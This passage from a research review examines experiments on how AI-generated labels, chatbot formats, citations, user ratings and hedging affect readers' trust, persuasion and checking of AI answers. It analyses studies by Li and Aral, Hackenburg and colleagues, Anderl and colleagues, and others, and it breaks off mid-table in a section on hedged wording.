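Participants could also sign up for the publisher's newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% did so, whichever image and label they saw. Readers who thought the image was AI-made were less likely to sign up, even when it was a real photograph. Adena and colleagues treat this belief as the cause of the lower sign-up rate. But they asked about the image after the sign-up decision and did not assign beliefs at random, so readers who already distrusted the publisher may have been more likely to think its image was AI-made.

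### What people do with labelled posts on real platforms

Most of these experiments asked people what they would share. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) instead looked at what people did on TikTok before and after it required creators to disclose AI-generated content, and found that disclosure reduced engagement. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the data covered about a million posts, and likes fell by 7 to 8% and comments and shares combined by about 7%.

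Most of the surveys that found no effect on sharing were too small to detect a drop of that size, so they don't conflict with it. In the TikTok data, creators decide for themselves whether to follow the rule, so the posts they label may differ from the rest in ways that also affect engagement. Carney and colleagues therefore also ran online experiments, and these too found that disclosure reduced engagement. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports separate research in which identical content drew less engagement when it had an AI label. The drop was smaller for "AI-enhanced" content than for "AI-generated" content.

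Lower engagement does not show that people believed the posts less. Much of TikTok is entertainment, and viewers may withhold likes because they think the creator put in less effort. Science Says advises creators to explain how much work went into a post. That advice would make little sense if viewers objected mainly to inaccuracy.

Field evidence on harm labels is also mixed. A study of Twitter warning labels, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found no overall effect on how people interacted with posts. However, labels that explained the problem or gave context could reduce interaction, which suggests that specific warnings have more effect than generic ones.

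Because labelled posts get fewer likes, creators have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, and they have a good chance of escaping detection if they stay silent. Platforms that rely on creators to label their own posts are therefore likely to miss more AI content, which makes the absence of a label weaker evidence that a picture is real.

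## Chatbot, article or search page: the same content in different formats

When someone gets information from a chatbot instead of a web page, up to three things change. The text looks like a reply from somebody. The reader can respond, and the chatbot can then answer objections or supply more facts. The wording and how confident it sounds are usually different too, because the model writes a new text for each question. An experiment that changes all three at once might show that a chatbot persuades people more than an article does, but it can't show which of the changes caused the difference.

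### The same words in a different display

Researchers can isolate the effect of appearance by putting identical text in different displays. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Huschens, Briesch and colleagues did this with 606 English-speaking participants. Everyone saw images of four short texts, about the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. One group saw them in a ChatGPT window, another on a Wikipedia page and a third as plain text. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well adjectives such as "accurate" and "honest" described each text.

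The display made no detectable difference to the ratings. The median rating for trustworthiness was 4.25 in all three groups, and the medians for competence ranged only from 4.25 to 4.33. These ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little room for a display to raise them. The texts also contained no major errors, so the experiment could not test whether a chat window makes false claims more believable.

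*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,222 participants received short answers to general-knowledge questions. The answers included errors. Some participants read them on what looked like a Wikipedia page, while others watched a screen recording of ChatGPT typing them out or a video of Amazon's Alexa speaking them. The wording was the same in each format, and participants could not ask their own questions.

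Half of the answers contained errors, and a careful reader could catch some of the errors without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it won't notice them. The table compares discernment across the three displays.

| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice vs encyclopedia page | Lower with voice (p < 0.001) | Lower with voice (p = 0.008) |
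| Typed chat vs encyclopedia page | No detectable difference (p = 0.212) | Lower with chat (p = 0.029) |
| Voice vs typed chat | Lower with voice (p = 0.02) | No detectable difference (p = 0.665) |

The evidence that voice makes errors harder to spot is therefore stronger than the evidence that typed chat does, although the paper's abstract gives the same conclusion for both. The two experiments' results on typed chat don't necessarily conflict, since the effect may be real but small.

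It is also unclear whether the conversational style caused the effect of typed chat, because a screen recording controls how fast people read, while a page lets them read at their own speed. To separate the effects of style and pace, researchers could show one group a ChatGPT answer as it is typed out and another group the same answer all at once.

The brand seems to have mattered little. In the second experiment, some participants got versions without the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, and the results were much the same. When Anderl and colleagues asked about the sources in general, participants rated online encyclopedias the most trustworthy, but they gave higher credibility ratings to answers spoken by Alexa than to the same answers on an encyclopedia page.

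### Why the early tests disagree

Anderl and colleagues suggest that Huschens and colleagues found no effect because their static images made ChatGPT seem less conversational. Another possibility is that the display matters mainly when the text contains errors. A newer experiment, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), supports the second explanation. It also used static images, but two of its four texts were false. One promoted drinking urine as a therapy, and the other said that most people with high blood pressure don't need medication.

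The 405 Polish-speaking participants saw the texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. They rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5:

| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no detectable difference to the credibility of true texts, which matches the result of Huschens and colleagues. Readers found false texts more credible in a ChatGPT window than in an article, by about 10% of the scale's range. That is roughly twice the largest drop in credibility that an "AI-generated" label caused in the bigger text experiments. Frequent chatbot users were no less affected than others.

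Readers found false claims even more believable in the forum post than in the ChatGPT window, so the effect isn't specific to AI. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero attribute it to the conversational format they share. But the displays differed in other ways. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum post had a username that hinted at medical expertise. The experiment also had no plain-text version, so it can't show whether the chat window made false claims more believable or the article made readers more critical of them.

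Two false texts are a small basis for a general conclusion. The researchers also excluded 49 people, about one in nine, who misremembered which format they had seen. They did this after the ratings, which may have made the three groups less comparable. Huschens and colleagues did not report checking whether participants remembered the format, so some of them may also have missed the difference between the displays.

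### A live exchange and a fixed message

None of these participants could talk to the chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a live conversation adds to persuasion, as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The researchers instructed language models to argue for a position on a political issue. Some participants discussed the issue with a model for up to ten turns, some read a 200-word message written by a model, and a control group saw no persuasive content. Everyone rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100.

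A message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with the control group, and a conversation with it moved them 2.94 points more than the message did. For the newer GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. By these figures, conversation was about 50% more persuasive than the message, although the paper gives 41% for GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

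The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, and the model could choose its arguments to suit the person. The extra persuasion could therefore come from interactivity itself, the additional time or the additional content.

The content of a conversation clearly affects how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Drawing people out or appealing to their moral values did worse than the bare instruction. The researchers also measured information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive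 effect across experimental conditions, and 75% among models that received their final training from commercial developers.

Density probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of conversation over a fixed message. At 0.30 points per claim, a conversation would need ten to twelve more claims than the message to account for the gap, but the average conversation in the study contained only 5.6 claims in total. The calculation is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies that differ in more than their number of claims, and because some models made far more claims than average. Still, it suggests that something else about talking to the model helped, such as having it answer the reader's own objections.

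In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), too, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness, for human experts as well as for the AI. When the researchers constrained the AI, participants gave it lower ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but not for qualities such as empathy. The AI and the experts both used text chat, so the chat format can't explain why the AI was more persuasive.

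In trials described by PsyPost (2026), interactive chats changed political attitudes no more than a single generic message did. The least effective method was often motivational interviewing, in which the persuader helps people explore their own reasons for changing. If conversation persuades largely by delivering information, a chatbot that mostly asks questions has little advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a far larger sample than earlier studies that found no advantage for conversation, so they could more easily detect a difference of three points.

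The most persuasive conversations were also less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The errors seem to have been a side effect of making more claims rather than a reason the conversations were persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Readers could still believe the errors, especially if a chat format makes mistakes harder to notice, as it did in the second experiment by Anderl and colleagues.

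A chatbot that is not pushing a position can improve people's judgement. The MIT Media Lab describes a study in which participants rated news items as real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. Their second ratings were more accurate. The study had no group that read the same information as plain text, so it can't show whether discussion worked better than reading.

Conversation can also make people more alert to missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (2024), participants judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant, sometimes without learning its grade. They reacted much more negatively to the missing grade, and were more likely to mention it, when the information came in a conversation than in a listing like those on the review site Yelp. People may expect a speaker to answer fully, and so treat an omission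 as a bad sign. The same expectation could lead them to accept what a speaker does say.

These effects depend on people being willing to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid but averaged seven, so they seem to have found the discussion engaging. But they had signed up for a study. Outside one, few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy, while many will read a short message that appears in front of them.

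### An AI or a human expert

People using a chat window may also think they are talking to either an AI or a person. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters when a chatbot argues against false beliefs. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a two-round conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also instructed the model to write in either a neutral or a human-like tone.

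Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the stated identity nor the tone made a detectable difference. Every participant had a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop an article with the same facts would have produced.

Not everyone in the "expert" group believed that a person was typing. In their comments, 45% implied that they did, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The results were similar when Boissin and colleagues excluded people who had suspected an AI. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result held even when the researchers assumed that the conversation had not changed the dropouts' minds.

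Other experiments suggest that readers discount what an AI says somewhat. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. Similarly, in the experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, belief fell further among people who thought they were talking to a human. Boissin and colleagues themselves cite a working paper in which corrections written by AI were more persuasive under a human expert's name. Whether readers think the source is an AI may matter more for some topics than others, but in all of these cases a chatbot openly presented as an AI still changed minds.

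Readers seem to care whether a chatbot is biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), participants who had learned to see the model as politically biased rated it 0.31 SD less persuasive after talking with it. They also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (0.10 SD).

### Names, voices and a friendly manner

A chatbot's name, picture, voice, small talk, or use of "I" can make it seem human. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that these cues prompt people to respond as they would to a person and to skip critical evaluation. The experiments only partly support this idea.

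Anderl and colleagues measured how strongly people felt they were dealing with an intelligent being. In their first experiment, this feeling averaged 3.7 out of 7 for the typed chat, 3.4 for the voice and 2.5 for the encyclopedia page. People who felt it more strongly also found the information more credible. But the researchers did not assign the feeling at random, so people who were inclined to believe the answers may have rated everything about them more highly.

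Boissin and colleagues assigned the human-like tone at random and found no detectable effect on belief. Random assignment makes this better evidence, but the researchers had designed the live conversations to look as if a person might be typing. A human-like tone may add little in that setting, and it could have more effect in a display that otherwise seems like a machine.

People can warm to a chatbot with a name and a personality. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), three groups of participants talked to a sociable chatbot called Drew, and each group rated its social appeal above 6 out of 7 on average. One participant reported forgetting that Drew was an AI. Because Drew was sociable in every group, these ratings can't show whether a name and a friendly manner make people believe more of what a chatbot writes.

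Researchers have to vary cues separately to find out which one matters. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) does this with eight versions of one chatbot, each with either a computer icon or a photo of a person, either the name "bot#156" or a human name, and either a machine-like or a friendly style. However, the study focuses on perceived risk rather than belief in particular claims. None of these experiments varied the word "I" on its own.

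People might still treat a chatbot as if it had a mind even after its human name and photo are removed. ChatGPT has neither, but only 43% of the 410 participants in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025) denied that it could be conscious.

Voice has the clearest effect of these cues, since it lowered discernment in both experiments by Anderl and colleagues. This may be because listeners can't go back to an earlier sentence to check whether it contradicts the current one, rather than because a voice seems human. Participants also found the spoken answers harder to follow than the written ones. A company that adds speech to a chatbot could reduce this problem by also showing the text on the screen.

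### Learning from a summary or from links

The text itself also affects how people judge an answer. Huschens and colleagues tested this separately by showing each participant two Wikipedia texts and two ChatGPT texts on similar topics, all in the same display. Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and slightly more engaging, and read them faster, but did not find them more competent or trustworthy. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for dictionary-style articles, so the result is weak evidence about how people judge the chattier style of its ordinary replies.

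Even when a summary is clear, people may learn less from it than from looking through sources. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about a topic from either AI summaries or ordinary web links and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used AI developed shallower knowledge, according to their own reports, human judges and software that analysed their writing (Science News Explores, *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*).

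The researchers also showed the advice to 1,501 people who did not know how its writers had done their research. These readers found advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET (2025). They saw no AI label or chat window, so they were reacting only to the text. But people had written that text, so the result doesn't show that readers would distrust the AI's own summaries.

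Melumad and Yun tested whether the difference arose because the AI summaries contained fewer facts than the web pages. It remained when both groups received the same facts. In an article about the research, Melumad explains that it also remained when everyone used Google and the researchers varied only whether people learned from ordinary results or an AI Overview, so ChatGPT's brand or chat window is unlikely to have caused it. Melumad and Yun think that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine information for themselves. Adding web links to ChatGPT's answers did not solve the problem. According to Melumad, people who already had a summary were not motivated to go on to the original sources.

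These experiments measured depth of knowledge, which is different from belief, and did not test whether people using AI were more likely to accept false claims. Someone can learn a few correct facts from a summary and believe them with good reason, yet know too little to give useful advice. PsyPost points out another limitation, which is that the participants were doing paid work and had little personal stake in the topics. People who need the information to make their own decisions might read further, whichever format they start with.

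## Citations, links and user ratings beside an answer

Most AI search tools put links beside their answers. A reader can open a link and compare the source with the answer, or just assume from the link that a source exists. An unopened link is equally reassuring whether it leads to good evidence, an irrelevant page or nothing. Other additions, such as a count of users who found the answer helpful, have no source for the reader to open.

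### One set of answers with different additions

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several of these additions on 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. They collected Google's AI answers to nine queries, such as "how often do adults need vaccines" and whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. Every participant read all nine in random order. One group saw the plain text with a notice that AI had created it. A second group saw the same text formatted as an ordinary featured snippet, with a notice that AI had not created it. Each of the other four groups saw the AI answers with one addition, which was clickable reference links, user ratings, coloured highlighting or a short explanation of how AI search works.

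After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged the five ratings into a measure of trust. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend. The table compares each display with the plain AI answer. To calculate the p values, the researchers reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often the reshuffled groups differed by as much as the real ones.

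| Display | Trust | p | Willingness to share | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search layout, "not AI" | +0.04 | 0.27 | +0.14 | 0.02 |
| Reference links | +0.09 | 0.03 | +0.12 | 0.04 |
| User ratings, high and low combined | +0.02 | 0.64 | +0.02 | 0.68 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.16 | <0.01 | −0.18 | <0.01 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | 0.77 | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the reshuffling test doesn't support this. Their main analysis treats each participant's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are. There is better evidence that people were less willing to share answers marked as AI, though this may be partly because the layout changed along with the notice.

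Links raised both trust and willingness to share, though the evidence was only just convincing. Trust rose by 1.5% of the scale's range, which was smaller than the drop that an "AI-generated" label caused in most of the larger text experiments. Links had more effect on people without a college degree.

### User ratings, colours and explanations

The user ratings showed the percentage of users who had found AI information on the topic helpful. The researchers drew each percentage at random, either from 65 to 95 or from 5 to 35. Trust was 0.21 points lower with a low percentage than with a high one, and willingness to share was 0.29 points lower. Average trust across high and low ratings combined was almost unchanged, so high percentages probably raised trust by about as much as low ones reduced it.

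Participants had no way of knowing that the percentages were random and therefore no evidence about the answer. On a real page, ratings would deserve some weight if users rated accurate answers higher than inaccurate ones, but that is doubtful when few users check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) describes a user study in which satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references, such as the Chinese model Qwen. Ratings from users like these would mostly reflect how plausible an answer seemed.

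The highlighting had a clearer basis, since green marked statements for which Google Search had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The colours therefore showed whether online content matched the model's statements, although Li and Aral describe them as showing the model's confidence. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower on trust, and 0.49 lower on willingness to share, than answers with both colours. If about half of the answers had only orange, these figures imply that the two-colour version barely changed trust compared with a plain answer, but Li and Aral conclude that both versions reduced it.

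Lower trust in the orange answers may have been appropriate, because the researchers marked claims in orange when other sources disputed them. But participants rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the disputed claims in particular.

The explanation, adapted from Google's own account of the strengths and weaknesses of AI search, made no difference on average.

### Faulty links

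Li and Aral prepared faulty versions of seven of the nine answers by replacing one link in each. The new link was broken in five of them and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the links group saw three of the seven answers, chosen at random, in the faulty version. They trusted those answers 0.02 points less than answers with sound links and were 0.01 points less willing to share them. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

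Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken. Their design supports a narrower claim, that one bad link in an answer does little to reduce trust, because they left any other links in the answer intact. For the two answers with irrelevant links, the estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the irrelevant link cancelled the whole benefit of having links.

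In a more serious case, Google's own answer about government policies to fight inflation included higher public spending and tax cuts, which are policies against *deflation*. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral left the answer and its links unchanged. This was one of only three queries for which links significantly raised both trust and willingness to share, even though the title of the cited article was enough to reveal the mistake.

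Bayes' rule shows how much the links should have changed readers' confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system's answers are right 80% of the time, and its links support 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. A reader who opens the links should raise their confidence from 80% to 92% if the pages support the answer, and lower it to 36% if they are dead or irrelevant. A reader who opens nothing has learned nothing about this answer and should stay at 80%.

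By this standard, readers who didn't open the links were right to trust answers with sound links and answers with faulty links equally, but they had no good reason to trust either more than an answer without links. Readers who did open the links should have trusted the answers with sound links much more. However many readers opened them, the links raised belief without helping anyone tell a supported answer from an unsupported one.

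Readers may have some reason to trust AI answers with links slightly more than those without. Links suggest that the system searched the web instead of answering from memory, and searching seems to help. Google's own tests found that its Gemini 3 model gave incorrect information 28% of the time when working alone, and the company says that AI Overviews, which search first, are more accurate. But that doesn't justify trusting an answer just as much after one of its links turns out to be dead.

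### The number and relevance of citations

If links work mainly as reassurance, more links might reassure readers more. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Their 303 participants each typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, followed by no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to pages that a Google search had found for that answer, while others got pages drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and moving the mouse over it showed the web address.

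Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers with citations scored higher than answers without them, but answers with five citations scored no higher than answers with one. Ding and colleagues suggest that a single citation is enough to satisfy people.

Answers with random citations scored lower than answers with relevant ones, so relevance made some difference here. A web address about an unrelated subject is easy to recognise as wrong, whereas Li and Aral's participants had to open a link to discover that it was faulty. Ding and colleagues also state that even random citations raised trust compared with no citations. However, the direct comparison in their main text covers only answers whose citations people had checked, and it shows no benefit from random citations. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 and those with none averaged 7.73, a difference that could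 be chance.

The effect of citations also depends on the type of question. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) asked participants to choose the more trustworthy of two responses, then measured whether added explanations changed their judgement. Naming the sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions, and participants largely ignored the named sources when the question was subjective.

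### How often readers check

Most AI users say they check its answers at least sometimes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the sources the AI provided.

Observed checking is much rarer. Ding and colleagues' participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%, and most participants never did so. Even this overstates checking, because participants could see a web address without reading the page. In the user study of references in chatbots, ChatGPT had the highest rates of the systems tested. Participants hovered over about 22% of its references and clicked about 12%. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding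 links led to about one extra click for every three answers and six more seconds on each page. The extra clicks became rarer as participants worked through the nine queries.

The few readers who check citations may already have doubts. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers less when they had inspected the citations, and took this as a sign that sceptical people check more. But inspecting a poor citation could also make someone sceptical.

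In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy without making participants feel they had to check them. When participants did check facts, they often went to the same sources as the assistant. That can reveal whether the assistant misreported a source, but not whether the source is wrong.

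Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users help explain the gap between what people say and what they do. One participant said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another admitted skipping the check when in a hurry. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each judged one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Source icons and confidence indicators changed first impressions slightly, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People using a chatbot at home often never learn whether an answer was right, so they may have only their first impression to go on.

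### Clicks on real search pages

Agarwal and Sen measured what happens to clicks when people search for their own purposes. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For some participants, chosen at random, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of the people in this group and the control group noticed no change or weren't sure. (A third group, sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, lost too many members for a reliable comparison.)

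Agarwal and Sen reported in an April draft that people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search when a summary appeared, and 0.61 times when a browser extension had removed it. Their revised results showed a 39.8% fall in these clicks. Searches in which people clicked no outside link rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches did not detectably change. The two groups behaved alike on searches that would not have produced a summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. The effect appeared only when the summary was at the top of the page, though Google, not the researchers, chose its position.

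Links inside the summaries made up for few of the lost visits, accounting for about 8% of all clicks. Combined with the figures from the draft, this suggests that people followed a link from roughly 3 to 10 of every 100 summaries, depending on whether the 8% covers all searches or only those with a summary. The laboratory studies found similarly low rates.

Fewer clicks don't always mean less checking, because many people open a result to read more or to buy something, not to test a claim. Agarwal and Sen did not measure what participants believed, so their experiment can't show whether the summaries left people better or worse informed. It does show that people with summaries came across other sources by chance less often. One man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died got a summary saying there were no credible reports of his death. He discovered the error because a headline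 directly below the summary read "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

### Whether the links support the answer

Checking citations is useful only if the linked pages contain the relevant evidence. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested this on 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers for testing language models. One AI model judged whether each AI Overview answered correctly, and another judged whether the cited passages supported every claim in it.

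| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that their links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Chance that an answer without full support is correct | at least 68% | at least 85% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. Out of 100 answers in February, 91 were correct, and about 51 of those lacked full support. Even if all nine wrong answers also lacked full support, 51 of the 60 answers without it would be correct, or 85%. The same calculation for October gives 68%. Between October and February the answers improved and their links got worse, so a reader who found that the links didn't fully support an answer had less reason to think the answer was wrong.

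Google objected that the study had "serious holes", pointing out that SimpleQA contains some incorrect answers and does not resemble what people usually search for. Google prefers its own researchers' corrected version of the test. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed, so Google's error rate on ordinary searches may be lower.

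These objections mostly concern the accuracy figures, but the figures on support have other weaknesses. A correct answer counted as unsupported if a single additional claim lacked a source, so the links may often have supported the part the reader wanted. Oumi found that the sources supported 67% of individual claims. It also compared each answer only with the passages the links pointed to, although the rest of the page might have contained the evidence. People checked the AI judges' work on only a small sample, and Oumi has a commercial interest in showing that its software finds errors. The true share of answers that a patient reader could not verify is therefore probably below 56%. But these problems affected both rounds of testing, so they don't easily explain the rise from 37%.

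The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated copy of the New York Times article, traces one wrong answer to its sources. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the right year was 1986. It linked to a Facebook post that didn't give a date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

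A source can also support a false claim. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's AI also ranked him first and cited his victory. Readers who followed the link would have found that the post matched the AI's summary.

The quality of the sources therefore matters as much as whether they match the text. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and compared AI answers with traditional results across 243 countries. The AI answers cited fewer sources that a media-rating database classed as highly credible, and more that it classed as having low credibility, than the traditional results did. In 2025, only 50% of AI answers about Covid showed references, compared with 92% of AI answers to other queries.

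Fluent writing can hide poor sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes expert reviews of a government-funded AI service that answered questions about the EU before a national referendum. The reviewers objected to a source in over a third of the answers based on open web searches, nearly always because they found it irrelevant or didn't trust it. The answers were fluent and on topic, so readers could not have judged the sources by the quality of the text. The service also never cited the country's most widely used and most trusted news source.

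### Tools that make checking easier

Kim and colleagues, whose work Warren and colleagues review, found that people who verified sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI's answer, though they still sometimes relied on wrong answers. The practical problem is that checking sources takes effort.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for judging whether AI answers are correct. They gave 162 Americans 15 AI-written answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article. Another could open the three paragraphs that a standard search formula picked as sharing the most relevant words with the answer. A third could open an AI-written explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct.

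| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The last two rows are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different errors. People with the AI explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers and did well overall only because most answers were right. They accepted right answers only 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 65 points for people with either the full article or the paragraphs.

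The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without making people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they made people somewhat more suspicious of all answers, including right ones. The explanations saved more time but also raised trust in the AI that wrote the answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people keep thinking about the task when a tool only finds evidence, but can stop when it also recommends a verdict.

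However, the test put AI explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its explanations sometimes disputed the answer anyway. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain its view, so they had reason to expect an impartial judgement, but the same model had written both the answers and the explanations. Participants might have found more errors if the researchers had prompted the model to look for them.

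Irons and colleagues also excluded responses from participants who had not opened enough of the supporting material, so the results show which material works best once someone reads it. A search page first has to get readers to open the material. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred sources in a drop-down panel inside the conversation, with the relevant extract attached to each claim. Aral and colleagues similarly propose that AI companies link every important claim to a specific passage, one click away. Both ideas make it easier to check sources and notice when a passage doesn't match the answer.

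Extracts have limits when an answer draws on many parts of a source. For short facts, such as a study's location, Irons and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. The full-article group also did better than people with the three paragraphs, but that difference was not statistically significant. Many AI search answers are summaries, so a display that shows extracts should also make it easy to open the whole source.

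## Signals that an answer may be wrong: hedges, highlighting and disclaimers

A link helps only the few readers who open it. A company can also warn readers directly that an answer may be wrong. It can have the model hedge, by writing something like "I'm not sure, but" before a doubtful claim. It can also highlight doubtful words or numbers in colour, or put a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" beside every answer. A hedge is strictly part of the text rather than the display, but the company can influence it through its instructions to the model.

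Hedges and highlighting can vary from one claim to the next, so they can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A standing disclaimer looks the same beside both, so it can only change how much readers believe the system overall. This helps if they trust the system more than its accuracy justifies.

How much a hedge should lower belief depends on how often the system also hedges when it is right. Suppose that a system answers 90% of questions correctly and hedges 60% of its wrong answers. Bayes' rule then gives these results (the numbers are invented):

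| Share of right answers that the system also hedges | Chance that a hedged answer is right | Chance that an unhedged answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 95% |
| 50% | 88% | 92% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% |

Readers have good reason to check a hedged answer when the system hedges selectively. But they learn almost nothing from the hedges, and lose little by ignoring them, if the system hedges half of its right answers.

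### How readers respond to wording and detail

Readers notice hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I would answer it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Every percentage the paper lists is a multiple of four, so each phrase was probably tested on only about 25 answers. The gap between 52% and 68% could therefore be chance, though the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be.

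Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied an answer's tone and amount of detail together. Each of the 304 American participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response to each. Responses with little detail had one source and one fact, while detailed ones had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. The model wrote each response in a hedged tone, a plain tone or an emphatic one that used words such as "undoubtedly".

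| | Hedged | Plain | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
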